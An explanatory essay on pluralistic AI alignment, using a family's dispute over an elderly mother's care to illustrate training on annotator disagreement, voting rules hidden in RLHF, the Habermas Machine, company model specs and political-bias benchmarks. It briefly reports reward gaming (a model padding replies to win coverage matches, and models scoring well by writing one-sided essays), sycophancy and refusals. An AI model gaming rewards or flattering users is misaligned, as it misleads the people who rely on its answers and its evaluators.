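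The model first learns from about 16,000 examples to write in a fixed format, with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several replies for each situation, a program scores them, and training shifts the model towards replies that score above the group's average.

Coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the reply includes, is worth up to 1.5 of the 2 points. A second model measures how similar each perspective in the reply is to each one on the reference list. The program accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match and the similarity is high enough, and it uses each perspective once. Uniqueness, the share of the reply's perspectives that differ from one another, is worth up to 0.3 points, and keeping to the format is worth up to 0.2.

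Suppose the reference list for Ana's question has five perspectives: her mother's safety, her mother's right to decide, her mother's attachment to the house, the burden on the children and the cost. A reply mentions safety, the danger of falls, the right to decide and cost. If the program counts the first two as the same point, the reply covers three of the five references, so its coverage is 0.6. Three of its four perspectives are distinct, so its uniqueness is 0.75. Replacing the remark about falls with one about the house would raise both scores.

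When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, one model's replies kept getting longer, which they interpret as padding to pick up more matches. When they gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the model's coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

With the chosen weights, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 on average for how well its replies expressed the reference perspectives. The same model scored 27.3 when Fu and colleagues merely asked it for several perspectives, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked in the same way. On OP-Bench, a separate test of how well replies represent people's views, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 0.441 to 0.428. Training clearly improved the smaller model on both tests, but it outscored GPT-5.4 only on the first, which came from the same collection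 as the training data.

That list is also the method's main weakness. A model wrote it, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour the values of majority groups. If no reference perspective mentions that some families see placing a relative in a care home as abandonment, including this view does not increase a reply's coverage.

### Evidence from training on disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether keeping disagreement, which might be fairer, produces a worse model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

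The researchers then made five versions of the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven language models. They compared the toxicity of replies from the trained and untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

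Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Discarding every reply on which people disagreed worked worst, but it also removed most of the data. The amount of data may explain some of the other gaps too, because keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many labels as keeping one per reply.

It cannot explain all of them, since averaging also leaves one label per reply and did about as well as keeping every answer. An average still changes when a minority finds a reply very toxic, whereas a majority label may not. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting, but it doesn't show that developers need to keep each person's answer. It measured toxicity, as scored by another language model, not whether replies represented people's views more faithfully.

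Ali and colleagues also found that recording the strength of a judgement is useful. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when they merged the ratings into two categories.

### Careless answers

Some disagreement is noise. Suppose 100 people answer a two-option question that they would all answer the same way if they read it properly, but 20 of them click at random. About 10 of those 20 will pick the wrong answer. The soft label will then record a 10% minority view that nobody holds, and a model trained on it would learn to represent that view.

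Kraus and Kroll therefore reject the argument that developers should keep every label because all answers to a subjective question are equally good. They recommend giving annotators practice rounds, keeping tasks short enough to avoid fatigue and running a pilot study to find out why people disagree. If the pilot shows that half the annotators read "Should she move?" as a question about medical advice, the developer can reword it. Kraus and Kroll also warn against defining vague concepts too strictly, which would bring back the problem with the television programmes.

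These precautions reduce noise but cannot show whether a particular dissenting label is a mistake. Modelling each annotator can help, because someone who clicks at random leaves no pattern to learn. But a thoughtful person with unusual views may also be hard to predict. Asking people why they gave their answers would often be simpler.

Another approach is to predict which items will divide people. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) does this for arguments that appeal to values. Training models directly to flag arguments that people would interpret differently worked significantly better than inferring the disagreement from models' predictions of the values involved. Developers could use such flags to decide where to collect more labels.

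### Whose judgements count

Even careful answers depend on whom the developer asks. Suppose 80% of people over 75 say the mother should stay, but only 30% of adults with elderly parents do. A sample of 60 older people and 40 adult children gives 48 + 12 = 60 votes out of 100 for staying. A sample of 20 older people and 80 adult children gives 16 + 24 = 40, so the majority changes even though opinions within each group are the same.

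Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat choosing the population as a separate decision from choosing between the three forms. They also show that a correct overall figure can hide large errors. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The overall figure is 50% either way, so the model looks perfect even though it has the groups reversed. If the groups were older people and their adult children, a chatbot could give Ana the right national figure and then give her the children's opinion when she asked what people her mother's age think.

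Checking each group separately would reveal this error, but estimates for smaller groups are less reliable, and demographic labels may not be the right way to divide people. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies, by 0.035. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, with agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorensen found that grouping people by their value profiles predicted their judgements far better than using the same number of demographic groups.

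People's differences can be described more accurately than by age or sex. But no data about what people think can settle whether older people's answers should count for more than their children's when the question is where an older person should live. A developer who takes a representative national sample has already taken a position on this by counting each person's answer equally.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

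Even if Ana accepts the 60% figure and trusts the sample, she does not know why those people would let her mother stay. They may have thought about independence in a way that would persuade her, or they may have assumed care homes are always grim. The finding gives her some reason to be less sure of her own view, but how much depends on how well the others understood the question and how good their reasons were.

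Lu and colleagues train their model to explain why people might disagree. The datasets contained no explanations from the annotators, so GPT-4o wrote the examples from the labels and the degree of disagreement, and people checked them. The explanations are therefore plausible but may not be the annotators' actual reasons. Where annotators have written down their reasons, Parappan and Henao can group the labels by similar reasons. They then train the model so that its predictions match how often each answer occurs within each group. This would separate people who want the mother to stay where she is because they respect her wishes from those who distrust care homes.

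In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that the reasons behind a disagreement are often its most valuable part. They are concerned about what they call perspectival homogenisation, in which developers suppress relevant disagreement without justification. They consider a disagreement relevant mainly when it can improve what people know, and they do not think every minority opinion deserves to be kept.

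Differences in people's backgrounds are most likely to add useful information when a task is complex or uncertain, or calls for knowledge that people acquire through experience. This can happen on factual questions as well as subjective ones. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard the only correct answer. On a routine task that needs little skill, these differences may add nothing.

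The same reasoning affects whom developers should ask. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. It holds that people can gain special insight into a form of oppression by reflecting on it and resisting it together. Members of the affected group are more likely to have this insight, but membership does not guarantee it. For hate speech, they recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations as well as recruiting more annotators from the group. For the family's question, a developer who followed this advice might look for people who have thought hard about life in care homes, including residents, rather than asking just anyone over 75.

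Fazelpour and Fleisher also propose changing how annotators work. Usually each person labels alone and the developer counts the results, so annotators don't have to defend their answers and don't hear what others noticed. Discussion can bring out more evidence, but it takes time and can cause friction. They suggest choosing carefully who hears from whom, or at least asking people to justify their labels. Developers could then give less weight to a label that rests on a false belief about care homes and more to a conclusion that several people reached by independent routes.

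This largely answers the complaint that a distribution gives no reasons, but somebody has to judge the reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher's advice on presenting disagreement to users also requires that judgement. They suggest that a balanced presentation may be best when competing views are equally well justified. When there is a justified consensus, they suggest presenting views in proportion to their support, so that outliers don't look more important than they are. A chatbot that followed this advice would have to decide whether the case for moving Ana's mother is as good as the case for letting her stay, and it couldn't decide that from the 60–40 split.

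## Settling disputes by a fair procedure

Ana and Ben may never agree on whether the case for moving their mother is as good as the case for letting her stay, but they might agree on a way to decide. Their mother could stay at home with a carer for six months, and they could let her doctor judge how it went. Whoever loses could then accept the decision as fair, even if they still think it is wrong.

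### Agreeing on how to decide

Rawls gave the best-known political argument for this approach. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that people who are free to think for themselves will go on disagreeing about morality and religion even when they reason carefully and in good faith, because the considerations are hard to weigh and people's experiences differ. He called this condition reasonable pluralism. A government that enforced one side's whole moral outlook would impose it on people with reasonable grounds to reject it, so Rawls looked for political principles that people with different outlooks could all accept.

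Iason Gabriel applied the argument to AI in 2020. In a passage Robinson quotes, he asks whether, without moral agreement, there is "a fair way to decide what principles AI should align with". His suggestions include building on principles people already share, perhaps those of human rights, and using Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Behind the veil, Ana wouldn't know whether she was the mother, the daughter who lives nearby or the son. She might then accept the principle that people who understand a risk may decide for themselves whether to take it.

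She might also choose protection from falls, in case she turned out to be the mother. Robinson points out that people can disagree about what they would choose behind the veil, and about how much a hypothetical choice should count. In her example, people behind the veil might choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm, although most real people might want cars that put passengers first. She therefore treats the search for shared principles as a first step that resolves some of the disagreement and leaves the rest for another method.

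Actual procedures can produce results that people with opposed interests accept. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Under the old rules, allocation depended on time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was likely to add, and critics asked whether this was fair to older patients and to urgent cases. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised.

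### The vote inside RLHF

RLHF also turns conflicting judgements into one result, and much faster. Because the reward model gives each reply a single score, training has to resolve the raters' disagreements. Developers usually describe this step as estimating what people prefer, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that it behaves like a particular voting rule.

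Their result concerns "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. A rater's values are hidden context if the data include only which reply the rater chose. Suppose the mother could also move in with Ana, and 100 raters compare replies that each recommend one of the three options. Sixty rank home first, then Ana's house, then the care home. The other 40 rank Ana's house first, then the care home, then home. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's option to each column's.

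| | Home | Ana's house | Care home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Ana's house | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Care home | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The Borda count ranks options by these totals, so Ana's house wins even though 60% of raters put home first.

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in score into predicted shares of raters, gives the same order. Training adjusts the scores until, for each option a,

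sum of predicted shares for a against the others = sum of observed shares for a against the others.

Raising an option's score raises all its predicted shares, so the option with the highest observed total must get the highest score. In the example, the best fit puts Ana's house about 0.3 above home and the care home about 1.2 below it. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer Ana's house to home, when only 40% do, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three comparisons. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

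The next stage of training can magnify a small lead. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result, which multiplies the model's original probability for each reply by e^(score/β), where β again sets the penalty for drift. If the original model recommended home and Ana's house equally often and β were 0.1, the trained model would recommend Ana's house about 21 times as often as home.

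One argument for choosing Ana's house is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank home last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrower majority strongly supports. Its critics object that it rewards bland answers. Favouring either kind of option is defensible, but a developer who uses the standard method has already chosen between them, perhaps without knowing it.

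Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training, and this routine step can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Home wins both of its contests, so the chatbot would now advise letting the mother stay.

Neither rule accounts for how much an option matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches it to mention them less. If 80% of users each lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20% each gain 10, mentioning them is worth 1.2 points per user on average but loses the vote 80 to 20. The researchers also proved that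 no method can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone. They warn that giving more weight to intense preferences can let a small group with extreme views decide.

Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If 21 of the 60 people who favour home falsely ranked the care home above Ana's house, the total for Ana's house would fall from 1.4 to 1.19, and home would win with 1.2.

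### Choosing a voting rule

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only rules for combining rankings that meet a few desirable conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The conditions are that the rule works whatever rankings people submit and produces a complete and consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too, and the group's choice between A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains what this result means for training.

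The Borda count violates the condition about A and B. If raters could choose only between home and Ana's house, home would win by 60 to 40. Adding the care home, which nobody ranks first, makes Ana's house win.

Arrow's theorem does not show that every procedure is unfair or that its results are meaningless. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that designers should relax Arrow's independence condition and let other options affect how two options are compared, which leaves many reasonable rules. Arrow also assumed that people submit only rankings, so his theorem does not cover rules that use information about how strong preferences are, when that strength can be compared between people.

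The remaining rules can disagree, however. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four submit the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count elects C, while instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option wins, most people would have preferred another. A third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these majorities and elects B.

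Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several replies to each request, and developers combine the rankings with a stated voting rule and train the reward model on the result. In another, whenever a user asks a question, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate many possible replies, and a simulated election picks one. The rule could also elect several replies, so that Ana would see, for instance, the three that best represent people's views.

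Later work has tested particular rules under the conditions of language-model training. One difficulty is that models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the training data contain four almost identical replies that recommend home, and raters split evenly when comparing them with each other. Each would have a Borda total of 2.7, against 2.6 for Ana's house, so home would win only because the data contained several versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. Developers must then decide how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

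A reward model can rank two replies wrongly even when all raters agree. All 100 raters prefer Ana's house to the care home, but a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every reply, so it cannot score each one independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for some sets of replies and raters, simple models of this kind rank a pair in the opposite order to every rater. The proof does not show how often this happens.

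Some researchers would drop the single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that, on average, no rival way of answering would beat it in raters' comparisons. Without the drift penalty, it would always recommend home in the family example, because home wins every direct vote. In the example with 23 voters, it would choose A, B and C with probabilities 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11, though someone who asks once would still receive only one of the three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under the usual assumptions about raters, no other method that uses only such comparisons has a substantially better worst-case guarantee for people's average welfare.

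Collecting slightly more data from each rater may help. If each person makes only one comparison, developers cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart under fairly mild assumptions. These are mathematical results about idealised raters, so it is uncertain how much they would change a real chatbot's advice.

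### The Habermas Machine

Unlike voting, which chooses among existing options, discussion can produce new ones. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, writes statements for a group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

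A group usually had five members, who never spoke to each other. Each member first wrote a short opinion privately, with reasons. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule that near-duplicates cannot distort to combine the predicted rankings, and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, and each wrote a criticism of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the group also ranked. Each member then chose between the winning original and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

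If Ana and Ben used it, the first statement might be that their mother should be as safe as possible. Ben might object that this ignores her request. A revised statement could be that she should stay for as long as she understands the risk, with a carer and a date to review the arrangement.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group was the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and nobody criticised and revised their drafts. In separate tests with the full process, members preferred the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time.

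Group members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation by either a person or a machine causes the effect.

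A statement that most people endorse could still ignore the minority. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues measured where each text stood between the two sides and found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29 and the revised ones 0.36. Members still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

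The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. This assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts. If Ana and Ben both wrongly believed that an alarm prevents falls, the machine could help them reach an agreement based on that mistake.

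Later discussion has focused on larger groups and on what people lose by not meeting. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that statements written to please thousands of people might become short and bland. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then looking for agreement between groups in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, but the essay says the idea still needs testing. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen relationships between the people deliberating. This matters especially for Ana and Ben, who will have to care for their mother together whatever they decide.

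### Representative statements and public constitutions

A group that cannot agree on one statement could publish several. In generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, language models write new statements and predict how much each participant would agree with them. The method aims to produce a short list that includes a representative statement for every sufficiently large group with a common view. With 100 people and a list of five, each statement would represent about 20 people. The 60 who favour home would be entitled to about three statements, perhaps giving different reasons, and the 40 who favour Ana's house to about two. The list would show the range of opinion fairly, but the family would still have to choose.

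People can also decide in advance on general principles for a chatbot. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues explain that a model revises its replies to fit principles from the list, and a model also judges which of two replies fits the principles better. Those judgements replace human ratings as training data. Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen the original principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research.

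In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

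Public drafting gives more people a say, but people agree most easily on general principles. Ana and Ben could both vote for "respect people's choices" and "protect people from harm", and would then disagree about which should prevail in their mother's case. Halpern and colleagues observe that somebody still has to use discretion when principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters that rank the possible replies. That would make the method explicit, but Ana and Ben could still disagree about how many votes each principle should have.

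### Agreement without shared reasons

People can endorse the same statement without understanding one another. Ana might accept "stay for now, with a carer" because she expects the arrangement to fail within a month, while Ben might accept it because he thinks it respects their mother's wishes. Neither would have learned anything about the other's reasons.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that deliberation should aim at meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on a choice, which people can have while still disagreeing about the choice. The Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science, attempts to detect it. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "she understands the risk", and rank the options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings.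 The index is

1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

Suppose Ana and Ben now rank the options identically, a correlation of 1, but their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.2. The gap is 0.8 and the index is −0.6. If they instead ranked the options in opposite orders (−1) and their ratings were almost as opposed (−0.9), the gap would be 0.1 and the index 0.8. On this measure, they reason together better in the second case, although they disagree almost completely.

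Flechtner counts the Habermas Machine among the systems that assume, without enough evidence, that language models can integrate different perspectives. His experiments had models deliberate with each other, so they do not directly test a system whose participants are people. But Tessler and colleagues mainly measured endorsement and changes of opinion, which cannot show whether participants came to understand each other's reasons. Giving people the index's questions before and after they use the machine would be a better test. Researchers have used the index in 19 human deliberations, and it reliably rose in successful ones. Even a high score would not prove that Ana understood Ben, since two strangers could get one if their reasons happened to match their choices.

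Tessler and colleagues reply that participants need not agree about the underlying question. A statement can describe several views, and people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, which the researchers call "settled disagreement". The statement can then serve as common information for later proposals. This defends the machine well as a way for people to live with a disagreement. But if people endorse a statement because the process was fair, their endorsement is weak evidence that its advice is right. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which is some evidence of understanding, though it is self-reported.

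### Who chooses the procedure

Someone also has to design the procedure. Google DeepMind's researchers vetted the questions for the Habermas Machine, chose its voting rule and decided that one round of criticism was enough. In an earlier version of the system, researchers tried several rules, from one that gave everyone's preferences equal weight to one that counted only the most dissatisfied participant's. Both rules reflect familiar ideas of fairness, but they can select different statements from the same opinions.

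People could vote on the rule, but they would need another rule to count those votes. In practice they stop looking for further rules when enough of them accept an arrangement, as patients and doctors eventually did with kidneys. Users of a commercial chatbot usually have no chance to agree on one. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that developers should ask for whom a system is aligned and what others lose as a result. A system can serve its developer very well while harming the people it affects. He therefore wants lasting institutions through which those people can challenge how developers set a system's objectives and evaluate it.

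A procedure that Ana and Ben both accept could be fair to each of them and still leave out their mother, who has the most at stake. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone a system will affect, and suggest that others represent those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children. The mother can state hers, and if Ana and Ben give her a vote, she and Ben will outvote Ana two to one. Ana might object that voting on where her mother lives assumes that wishes should decide the matter, which is what she and Ben disagree about.

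## Setting out the sides without a verdict

A chatbot could explain the case for moving the mother and the case for letting her stay, each as well as its supporters would, and leave the decision to the family. This would avoid both a vote and a verdict. The large American developers mostly want their models to treat contested political questions this way. They aim for even-handedness, which means engaging equally well with opposing positions, whichever side asks. A chatbot fails at this if it gives Ana a well-argued page and Ben a half-hearted paragraph.

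### Reasons for reticence

A friend who tells Ana to move her mother influences one family, but a chatbot with the same leaning influences everyone who asks. Suppose a million families ask it, half of them are inclined to let the parent stay, and its advice changes the minds of 5% of that half. Then 25,000 more people go into care homes. A thousand human advisers would lean in different directions, so their mistakes would partly cancel out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues similarly that, without restraint, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

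The leaning may also be hard to see. If the raters who trained a chatbot happened to worry about falls, it will tend to recommend moving, and Ana won't be able to tell from its reply where that tendency came from. Asking the chatbot whether it is biased won't help much, because its answer comes from the same training.

The decision belongs to the family. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, or suggest waiting before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Yudkowsky gave similar advice about extrapolating a friend's wishes.

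Reticence can be useless, as with the therapist in andreiski's example, but it doesn't have to be. A chatbot could withhold its opinion on which consideration should take priority and still tell Ana that her argument depends on a premise Ben rejects, ask whether she would still hold it for a neighbour refusing an operation, and work out the three-year risk of a fall.

### The companies' written rules

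OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision up to mid-November. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. As OpenAI (2025) explains in an earlier edition, developers and users cannot override the highest-ranked rules, and they can override a "user-level" default only by asking explicitly. Context alone can override a "guideline", so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

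Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. When OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, it kept objectivity as a firmer requirement, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks a person wants to hear.

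That last clause is meant to prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one of the Spec's new examples, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good reply gives both the supporters' and the critics' views, while the bad one opens by complaining about the court's conservative majority. Under the same rule, a chatbot that remembers Ana's earlier messages in favour of moving should not quietly tilt its answer towards moving, though it should write her the best case for it if she asks.

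The Spec treats a person's own priorities differently from their politics. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. So if Ana had said that she never wants to override her mother's wishes, the chatbot could apply that standard and tell her so. The line between a priority and a political perspective will not always be this clear.

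Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in its present form in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people on opposite sides of deep moral and political divides. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold in terms that the position's supporters would recognise.

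The two documents mostly agree on what a reply to a political question should look like, but differ more in how they try to get it. The Spec consists largely of rules for action with ranked exceptions, while the constitution relies on character and judgement. thezvi thinks the October revision widened this contrast. A dispute like Ana and Ben's, which is moral but hardly a hot-button issue, tests the difference. Under the constitution, Claude's reticence applies mainly to hot-button issues, so Claude seems to have more room to give Ana a frank answer if she asks for one.

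Neither company wants its model to be balanced on every question. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent only on questions where informed and reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly. OpenAI's 2025 versions told the model to give views attention according to the evidence for them, and to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If Ben claimed that his mother was no more likely to fall at home than in care, a chatbot following either company's document should correct him.

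These statements describe what the companies want. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

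Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this requirement partly by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write both principles into their contracts, collect documents such as usage policies and model cards from vendors, and make sure users can report outputs that break the principles.

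The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma. Many Americans see those as ordinary aims of fair treatment, and many others agree with the order, so the government's definition of neutrality takes a position on a question that divides the public. The order covers only what agencies buy, so it does not tell a company how its chatbot should answer Ana. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to train one model for everybody.

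### Testing with paired prompts

Researchers usually measure even-handedness by sending a model the same request from opposing sides. One prompt could ask for an essay on why families should move a parent at high risk of falling, and the other on why they should respect the parent's refusal to move. A grader, usually another language model, then checks whether the two essays are equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

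Anthropic did this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The grader, itself a Claude model, judged Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged the other side's arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Since their even-handedness scores were almost the same, a model can evidently score well by writing a one-sided essay for each side.

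OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each question worded in versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political emotion, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering a question one-sidedly, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced most of the remaining bias.

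The press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and measures a set of behaviours instead. The objection is fair, but the behaviours are worth measuring. If a chatbot matches an angry user's tone and adds to it, Ana and Ben could each come away surer that the other is unreasonable. A bigger limitation of both tests is that each company wrote the prompts, chose the standard and graded its own products. Both companies have since replaced the models they tested.

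In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge which way answers from 24 models to 30 political questions leaned. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

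Because the parties agree, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. But if the facts on a question suit one party, a model that reports them correctly will look biased to many readers. Ratings like these show how an answer comes across, which matters for trust, but someone still has to check separately whether the answer is right.

### VAL-Bench and a different ideal

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, also use paired prompts but reward something else. They collected about 115,000 pairs from Wikipedia sections with titles such as "Criticism" and "Scandals". Each pair asks the model to explain opposite positions on one issue, often with the words "you believe", as in a request to explain why you believe sweatshops are a net negative for workers and another to explain why you believe they are beneficial. A second model rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 for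 complete opposition to +2 for complete agreement. The final score is

(average rating + 2) × 100 / 4,

which runs from 0 to 100. For a pair of prompts about Ana and Ben's mother, the possible results would include these:

| Replies to the two prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| Both defend letting her stay | 100 |
| Both take the same neutral position | 100 |
| Both refuse to give an opinion | 100 |
| One refuses, the other gives an opinion | 50 |
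| Each argues the side its prompt asks for | 0 |

The two ideals differ in the last row. Two equally good essays on opposite sides would do very well on Anthropic's test but earn no credit on VAL-Bench. Gupta and colleagues want a model to have stable values that a user cannot reverse by rewording the question, but they don't judge the values themselves. They do not treat hedging as inconsistency, but they report refusals separately as a drawback, since a model that never answers has not expressed any values.

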